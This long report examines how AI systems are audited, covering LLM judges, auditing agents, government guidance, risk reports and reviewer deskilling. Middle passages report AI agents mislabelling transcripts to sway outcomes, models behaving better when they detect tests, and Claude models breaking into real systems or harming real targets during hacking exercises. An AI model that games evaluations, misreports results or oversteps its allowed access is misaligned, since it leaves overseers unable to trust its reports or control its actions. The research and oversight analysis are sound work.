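Using a second model to check the first can save human time. It works best if the two make different mistakes, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

A model acting as a judge may favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated its own answers as winning about 10% more often than human graders did, and an early version of Claude favoured its own by about 25%, but they had too little data to be sure that the models were biased towards themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, so choosing a judge from a different company may not prevent this bias.

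They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that were both wrong would agree by chance a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so not all of the extra agreement comes from similar training.

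The effect on an audit could be large. The model that judged the bank's chatbot missed 10 of the 50 failures. A second judge that also missed 20% of failures, but independently, would miss about two of those 10. If it repeated 60% of the first judge's misses, it would miss six. The 60% is only an illustration here, since nobody has measured the overlap between these two judges, but an auditor could measure it on transcripts that people have graded. Without that measurement, a second model's agreement may add little evidence.

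An AI grader could also have a stake in the result. In high-stakes simulations described by Anthropic, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations were designed to expose such behaviour, so they don't show how often a grader would do this in ordinary use. But they give auditors a reason to plant transcripts with known grades, especially when the grader's scores affect its own successor or a related model.

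### Agents that investigate

Some newer tools hold the conversation with a model as well as grading it. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, an auditor agent acts it out with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried it on 14 leading models with 111 scenarios. A second version, released in January 2026, included changes intended to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

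One result from the first trial shows why a person might want to read beyond the score. In some scenarios, the model discovered wrongdoing at a company and could report it. The researchers also wrote versions in which the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea, and models sometimes tried to report that too. A judge could correctly record an attempt to report wrongdoing in both versions, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model was acting to prevent harm. The harmless versions revealed this problem, and a model could have proposed them too.

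Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding kind of interpretation in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An AI investigator had to identify the hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Repetition evidently helps when one run misses a clue that another finds, but it would help much less with a clue that the investigator consistently misreads. Today's models would probably miss and misread fewer clues.

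Machines are the only practical way to search very large volumes of material. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set while gathering material for METR.

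Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing as bad or worse, which is reassuring as long as the initial scan flagged every transcript that mattered. The original miss happened because the first search didn't cover enough transcripts, not because Claude graded one incorrectly.

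### What Singapore and NIST advise

Companies that use these methods can follow official advice from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media authority ran in 2025. In the pilot, 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot's report recommends using LLM judges, but with skill and caution, and checking them against human graders. It also advises testers to examine the steps inside an application between the user's question and the final answer. For the bank's chatbot, a tester might find that it gave the wrong loan limit because it had retrieved an old price list. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme.

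NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces AI 800-2, draft guidance published in January 2026 on evaluating language models with automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such evaluations can't meet every objective.

An international network of government AI institutes is more restrictive. Its best-practice document of July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes adversarial testing and tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. An evaluator who follows the document can therefore produce a sound number and still have no guidance on what it means. Leaving out interpretation may be sensible, since the same number can mean different things to a bank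 and a hospital.

### Scores near a limit

Statistics can settle part of the doubt about a score close to a limit. In a companion publication, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Auditors usually want to know the generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. NIST estimates it with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. It demonstrated the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

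The same distinction could change the result for the bank. Suppose the chatbot fails 62 of 1,000 conversations (6.2%) and the limit is 4.5%. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 4.7% to 7.7%, and the chatbot clearly fails.

But suppose the auditor created only 50 customer profiles and ran each one 20 times. Conversations with the same profile tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 3.7% and 8.7%, so the chatbot might be within the limit for customers in general. The auditor could narrow the interval by writing new profiles, but running each existing one another 20 times would barely help.

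Software can do this calculation and recommend the new profiles, but it can't derive from the data whether an uncertain result should count as a pass. If the auditor passes any chatbot whose interval includes the limit, the bank benefits from weak testing. If the whole interval must lie below the limit, the bank has to pay for enough conversations to show that it does. Someone should choose between these rules before seeing the score.

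A dispute over one number at Anthropic shows how much the choice of words can also matter. The company treats AI progress at twice the pace it would have without AI help as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

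METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public description. Both fit 1.97, but only the public description implies that the threshold was still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

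### Tests that models recognise and tests that go wrong

An AI model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of an auditor's tests, it will break the rules in 2.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If it suspects only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in 9.1% of those. The auditor would also see 2.8% from a model that breaks the rules at that rate in both tests and real tasks, and no number of extra tests of the same kind would distinguish the two models.

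Evaluators therefore test whether models recognise that they are being evaluated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety work. The researchers also analysed whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use, and whether they tended to do so. A model that can tell the difference might still behave the same way in both, so this ability alone doesn't invalidate the results.

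Another method is to interfere with the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes an experiment that suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was. Deception and power-seeking changed little. The intervention may have changed more than the model's belief about being tested, so the cause of the extra cooperation is uncertain. In a separate case, a tool that translates internal activity into words indicated that the model had recognised a safety test, though it appeared to refuse for genuinely ethical reasons.

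Secret test questions don't solve this problem. NIST has a new programme that evaluates models on blind data, to keep them from seeing the data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents memorisation, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even when the questions are new.

Claude made the opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, in the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. In its assessment of September 2026, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. One could instead blame the test, since the assignment was to break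 into simulated computers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim.

The two explanations are compatible, since the faulty setup explains how the models reached real systems and their disregard of the evidence explains why they carried on. A judge with a rubric for "unauthorised access" would have flagged these transcripts correctly without deciding how much the models were to blame. To decide that, an investigator has to consider what would have happened if the setup had been correct, or if the models had heeded the evidence.

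In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. To test whether the model had simply thought everything was simulated, the institute later replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

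Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often mentioned that they were being tested. They may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both. The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on the same day, so outsiders can at least compare two interpretations.

### One conclusion, different reasons

METR's review of Anthropic's claim about misalignment is a good example of expert interpretation, because the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a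 blog post on the changes.

No single test could support such a conclusion, so Anthropic built an argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because failing to find serious misconduct is good evidence that there is none only if the model couldn't have hidden it.

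Anthropic also argues that its alignment tests would probably have revealed severe and widespread misalignment. It says a model trying to cause harm would need several attempts, monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff could then respond. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it says current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps towards a catastrophe. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

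Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

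If a model has caused no catastrophe, it may be well behaved, it may be badly behaved but monitored well enough to be caught, or it may be badly behaved but not capable enough to succeed. All three explanations predict roughly the same record, so an observer can't easily tell which one is keeping the risk down.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason still matters. In it, the risk is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, times the chance that it then evades the safeguards, times the chance that it then has the skill to cause a catastrophe.

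| | Misaligned | Evades safeguards | Has the skill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who trusts alignment and safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Reader who trusts only limited capability | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| The second reader, after a more capable model appears | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The first two readers would describe the current risk the same way but give very different advice about the next model. The second reader's estimate rises a hundredfold once lack of skill no longer limits the model, while the first reader's stays at 0.05% because it already assumes a skilled model. An audit that reported only "low" would hide the disagreement most relevant to what the company does next.

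A language model could write an argument like Anthropic's, or METR's reply to it. The risk report already includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Such a review may find gaps that people missed, but readers have to allow for shared errors and for the reviewer belonging to the family of models whose trustworthiness is in question. The best protection is to spell out the argument so that others can challenge each step.

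### Asking the staff

Developers need other evidence when their tests become too easy. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

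One substitute is to ask the people who use the models every day. Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of the models for its February 2026 risk report, as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which can matter in a small survey.

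METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

Asking more people wouldn't remove every problem, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the timings showed they had been 19% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is a better reason for caution, because staff surveys ask for similar estimates.

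Outside experts depend on opinion too. Brinsa reports that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress on well-specified tasks was the judgment of most of the staff who worked on its assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic had most of the evidence METR found most informative removed from the public version to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't work through most of the reasons for the experts' conclusions.

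Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop on the basis of opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and good scores may only show that a model learned in training to do well on the tests. On this view, it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims. Confidentiality can be a legitimate reason to withhold evidence, but it makes expert opinion harder to correct. A one-off opinion about an unprecedented risk also can't be calibrated the way an LLM judge can.

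### Which readings to delegate

An auditor can reasonably leave the interpretation of a result to a machine judge when people have agreed on what counts as a failure, the same question comes up many times, and someone has measured the judge's errors against fresh human grades. Suitable questions include whether a reply reveals another customer's details and whether an interest rate matches the bank's price list, though ordinary software can check the rate without a language model. Changing the judge, the rubric or the chatbot can change the error rates, so they have to be measured again after any such change.

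Calibration is much harder when the case is unusual or the graders disagree about the rule. It is also hard when a model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, since the transcripts can look the same either way. Any interpretation of these results needs a written argument that includes the main alternative explanation, the evidence against it, and what finding would change the conclusion. A machine may draft this argument, and may well do it better than a hurried auditor, but the bank, a regulator or a rival expert must be able to dispute it.

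Suppose the judge and the human graders agree that 41 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies are failures. In nine more, the chatbot sent women to an adviser, and the graders can't agree whether this was prudent or discouraging. The failure rate is 4.1% without those nine replies and 5.0% with them, so they determine whether the chatbot meets a limit of 4.5%. The auditor should publish both figures, choose one and give the reasons, including how the chatbot answered men with the same income and debts. If it sent those men straight to the application form, the bank will struggle to defend the lower figure.

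## Whether automation erodes the skill that review depends on

An auditor who can tell whether those nine replies were prudent or discouraging has probably read many transcripts, most of them dull. If an LLM judge reads the dull ones from now on, newer auditors will face the hard cases without that practice, and reserving those cases for people works only if people still learn to judge them.

Deskilling can mean that experienced people lose a skill they no longer use, or that beginners never acquire it. An experienced auditor's decline could show within months, but a gap in beginners' training might not show until the auditors who learned to do the work by hand have retired.

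### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had all but abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions and adds detail to the later ones.

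Hampton (2005) ran an experiment to test four propositions about when people rely on a decision aid, meaning that they build its methods and output into their own decisions. The results supported three of them. Among people with little or moderate experience, the least experienced rely on the aid most. People rely on it more when the task is more complex. Experienced people facing a complex task rely on it more if it approaches the problem as they do. The fourth proposition was that these experienced people also rely on the aid more if they know it well, but the experiment couldn't test this because every participant claimed to know the aid well.

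Two more propositions are that an expert's decisions should improve, because the expert can treat the aid as a colleague and argue with it, and that a beginner with an expert-level aid is more likely to decide badly. The last two are predictions that long use weakens individuals' expertise and that a profession that depends on such aids stops adding to its own knowledge.

In their extension, Sutton and colleagues try to explain why. Beginners put their effort into completing the steps on the screen, learn only the surface features of a problem, and mistake the ease of the work for their own competence. Experts lose skill through "skill layoffs", periods in which the system does the work for them. Software that dictates each step should therefore harm beginners most, and software that doesn't show its reasoning should weaken experts too.

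The evidence is stronger for beginners than for experts. McCall and colleagues (2008) taught one group of management accountants with a computerised knowledge system and another with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the course, but worse in a test several weeks later when neither group had its materials. Dowling and colleagues (2008) had audit seniors identify risks by hand. Those whose firms used highly restrictive audit software did significantly worse than those whose firms allowed more freedom. That result comes from real auditors, but firms that choose restrictive software may also recruit and train differently.

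### Seven years without a fault

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, where some accountants could no longer do a task that software had done for them. The researchers had gone there to ask about automation in general and learned this by chance. The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm.

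The task was fixed asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like machines and buildings. It is difficult because a company can write off the same asset at different speeds in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. The machine's value in the two records differs by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. An accountant has to keep track of this difference for every asset, and a mistake can be very hard to trace years later.

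In 2008 the firm adopted software that did all of this, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports in the tax office's own format. The errors that used to prompt questions from the tax office almost disappeared, and the accountants began to submit the reports without examining them, although they were still legally responsible for them. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant pasted in the answer that the software suggested. The software could display its reasoning, but the accountants rarely looked at it. Another accountant often stopped paying attention during training because everything had been "thought out behind the software".

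Managers had foreseen some of the risk, so they appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. But they didn't test what the others knew or require them to attend the courses, and with results this good, neither seemed necessary.

In 2015 management replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the accountant with the expertise left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The accountants had not recorded the differences between the two sets of write-offs because they hadn't realised that the old software had been recording them. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to reconstruct the figures.

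The study covers one firm, and only four of the employees interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had measured their skill while the software was running, so the account relies on memory. Two of the accountants had joined at around the time the software arrived, so some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to learn. The software also never failed. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and blamed the team's complacency. The manager may be right that the software was worth having, since seven years of correct reports are valuable. But for much of that time, the accountants responsible for the reports could not have told whether they were correct.

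A certifier that rents a language model is more exposed than this firm was, because developers retire and update their models much more often than once every seven years.

### What audit firms have noticed

Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, applied the theory to AI tools in financial audit. They interviewed 14 people, most of them partners or managers at the largest firms. The interviewees described a cautious approach in which their firms gave AI narrow tasks, generally left its use optional and trained junior staff in the technology. They observed no clear loss of competence, although several interviewees worried about juniors. One partner said that a tool given only a little of the work won't learn enough to do it well, but that auditors lose experience if the firm hands over tasks that need a lot of judgment.

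The interviews are good evidence of what firms intend, but they only weakly support the claim that nobody has lost any skill, because managers at the accounting firm would also have reported no problem at any time before 2015.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) used more than 407,000 résumés to follow 648 American audit offices from 2011 to 2019, and compared offices that hired AI specialists with offices that had none. Auditor jobs at the offices with AI specialists increased by 4.3% relative to the others, mainly at junior and middle levels. Those offices also gave more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business and whether their internal controls worked. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if automation were already removing trainees and weakening audits.

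But these auditors had their tools, so the results don't show how well they would have worked without them. Many had also learned the job before their office used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a "stock–formation gap", in which large datasets on AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are small. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. An office can also employ more juniors than before while giving each of them less practice, and Law and Shen's data end before generative AI, when junior auditors probably still read most of the documents themselves.

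### Doctors who search less

The most direct measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Two studies measured how well doctors did without the AI after getting used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered three Norwegian clinics.

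| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 experienced and 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before AI arrived, 648 afterwards | 1,753 before AI arrived, 1,521 after its removal |
| Timing of the second measurement | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Measure | Share of examinations that found an adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer | Share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
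| Result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3%; neither change significant |

The Polish fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that still needs proper testing. The fall was also oddly fast, since doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively on the days without them.

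Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference between the studies in a similar way, suggesting that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. Their result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so they might have improved anyway. The study had no comparison group of similar trainees who never had AI, so it can't show whether these doctors learned less than they would have without it.

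Reading transcripts is like colonoscopy in that the reviewer is looking for something rare in a long run of normal material. After using an LLM judge, an auditor might well read less carefully without it. The comparison is much weaker for ambiguous cases, because a pathologist can settle what a growth is by examining it under a microscope, while no such test exists for discouragement.

### Programmers who don't learn

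*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic that bears more directly on beginners. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the scores.

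Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it covers only a single session, so it doesn't show whether the slower learners would have caught up a month later. A junior auditor who meets an unfamiliar kind of AI system is in much the same position as these programmers. Finding errors is also the part of programming most like review.

Two other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and they asked more often when help cost less. The help may not explain all of the difference, because people who ask may differ from those who don't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who practised in a style associated with AI improved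 more slowly, but users linked to teams for two leading international contests did not. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to help them practise rather than to do the work for them.

None of these studies measured people who audit AI systems. Park and colleagues' student experiment comes closest to testing for skill loss, because comparing its unaided sessions could show whether students who had AI help first did worse alone than those who started alone. But a 12-minute session is too short to show much about skill loss over a career. A certifier could learn more by having some new auditors grade without an LLM judge for a year, then testing all the new auditors on the same transcripts without help.

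### Whether the skill can be allowed to lapse

Some people doubt that these losses matter. A partner told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that the skills juniors need for repetitive work "can become obsolete in future", and that juniors are gaining many new technical skills anyway. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept the loss of some skills, such as changing gears by hand once cars do it automatically. Few auditors would miss grading a thousand transcripts, which is tedious and which people do inconsistently.

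Simple arithmetic supports the partner. Suppose an LLM judge gets 100 of 10,000 transcripts wrong. A practised reviewer who reads them all catches 60 of the errors and leaves 40, while one who is out of practice catches 30 and leaves 70. If the certifier switches to a judge that makes only 10 errors, even the out-of-practice reviewer leaves seven, at the same catch rate. On these figures, the certifier should spend its money on the better judge.

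Certifiers would have difficulty confirming that the new judge makes only 10 errors, because they check its grades against fresh human ones. In the earlier example, a sample of human grades corrected the judge's estimate of the bank chatbot's failure rate to the true 5%, just over the limit of 4.5%. If the graders are out of practice and recognise only 60% of the failures, the same correction gives about 3%. The chatbot then passes, and the judge appears to raise far more false alarms than it does, so the certifier would blame the judge for the graders' mistakes.

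A skill can lapse fairly safely if something other than human judgment can expose the machine's mistakes. A script can check an interest rate against the bank's price list even if the auditor remembers little about interest rates. Losing the skill of recognising discouragement is much riskier, because the certifier measures the judge against human grades. Transcripts with known answers help, but someone with the skill has to write and update them.

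An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. A judge may be right for months and then misread a whole category of replies after the bank launches a new product. Its reviewers would be least practised at that point. Hancock (2014), quoted by Sutton and colleagues, warned that people who are rarely required to respond will rarely respond when required. The accounting firm's skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017, around two years after it dropped the software. A bank deciding whether to take its chatbot offline can't wait that long for an auditor's skills to recover.

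New skills don't fully replace the old ones either. In *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (Athow, 2025), Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers who studied the accounting firm, says that writing a good prompt and evaluating the answer are different skills, and that both require knowledge of the field. An auditor who manages ten AI agents expertly still has to notice when all ten have misunderstood what the bank's customers were asking.

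### Keeping reviewers in practice

In the same interview, Ruissalo and a colleague, Esko Penttinen, suggested workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, and regular checks in which staff must justify an output. The proposals are sensible, but little evidence supports most remedies of this kind.

Regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. In the Polish study, doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 examinations analysed after the AI arrived (47%) without it. If the AI caused the fall in detection, this much unaided work did not prevent it. The Norwegian result leaves open the possibility that a longer break works better than alternate days, but neither study compared the two. Auditors have an easier option, which is to grade a sample before they see the judge's verdicts. This already helps against automation bias and would also give them practice.

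Certification rules neither require nor prevent practice at grading without the judge. An auditor can meet the experience requirement even if software does most of the reading. But faster software doesn't reduce the required audit time, so auditors could spend some of the hours saved on this practice.

The case for rotation is based largely on the accounting firm, which relied on one person's knowledge and then lost that person. Rotating the role would have left more people able to do the work, though perhaps none of them as well as that person did. Nobody has compared the two arrangements at the firm.

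There is slightly more evidence for simulated cases. The accounting firm used worked examples to rebuild its skills, and the skills returned. But the accountants were also studying the law, attending compulsory courses, writing manuals and doing the real work by hand, so the examples may explain only part of the recovery. Simulations can at least include failures that an auditor might otherwise see once in ten years.

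Explanations seem to help only if people see them. The accounting firm's staff hardly ever opened the explanations their software offered. Arnold and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, found that showing explanations automatically can reduce deskilling among beginners. An LLM judge could show a junior auditor its explanation with every grade.

The argument for apprenticeships rests on how expertise develops. Sutton and colleagues describe expertise as knowledge of how the parts of a task fit together, which is hard to acquire when each person or program handles only one part. A junior would see those connections by following a single audit from scoping to final report alongside an experienced auditor, but not by spending the same months clearing flags. This theory is plausible, but no trial of apprenticeships supports it.

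Tests without AI can show whether a skill is fading, though they don't maintain it. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians both with and without their tools. A certifier could give each reviewer 50 transcripts twice a year, 25 of them with known failures. If one reviewer's detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, or from 20 failures to 15, that could easily be chance. The same drop across ten reviewers, from 200 failures to 150 out of 250, would almost certainly not be chance, so the certifier should look at the combined results before it concludes that its staff have kept the skill.

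## What a signature is worth when software has done the work

Even when a certifier's reviewers are in good practice, someone still has to sign the certificate. Sign-off ties the conclusion to a person or firm that others can sue, fine or strike off a professional register. Readers who can't inspect the evidence then have someone to pursue if the conclusion is wrong, and they may also have a reason to believe it.

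A signature's value as evidence depends on when the signer refuses to sign. Suppose 80% of the companies that ask for a security report have sound controls. If an auditor signs for 95% of the sound companies and 10% of the unsound ones, a reader who sees the signature can be about 97% confident that the company is sound. If the auditor still signs for 95% of the sound companies but also for 60% of the unsound ones, that confidence drops to about 86%. If the auditor signs for everyone, it stays at 80%, however well qualified the auditor is.

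Many companies fix their faults before the audit, so a high pass rate isn't a bad sign in itself. But to judge what a signature is worth, a reader needs some idea of what would have made the signer withhold it.

### SOC 2 and the platforms that supply its evidence

In the United States, software already prepares much of the evidence for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which a licensed accountant must sign. Companies that handle other firms' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, use the reports to show customers that they protect it. A report can cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A clean report, like a FedRAMP certificate, is not evidence that a chatbot treats women fairly.

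The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls work and is not a certification. The opinion provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit, and state law requires a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to perform the examination.

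Clients used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. A compliance platform now connects to the client's systems and pulls the evidence into a dashboard, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). AICPA's *FAQs* (2026) describe such tools as a way to make SOC 2 examinations more efficient. Dozens of vendors now sell them.

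Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send their clients to them. Their marketing sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. An accounting firm with five licensed accountants who each work 1,800 hours a year could spend four and a half hours on each of 2,000 reports if the accountants did nothing else. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from such a firm could be identical apart from the client's logo.

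### The allegations against Delve

A month later, in March 2026, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver made a much more serious accusation. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the vendor Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of customers, including the writer's employer. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, promising to use AI to make companies compliant in days, and it raised $32 million from investors in July 2025. DeepDelver's claims are allegations, not the findings of a court or regulator.

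DeepDelver describes Delve's product as requiring very little of its users. Clients could adopt ready-made policies, ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place. A public page listing the client's security measures was available before the client had done any work. Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, but dropped the price to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 also covered a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the client's systems), so the test was priced at no more than $30 an hour.

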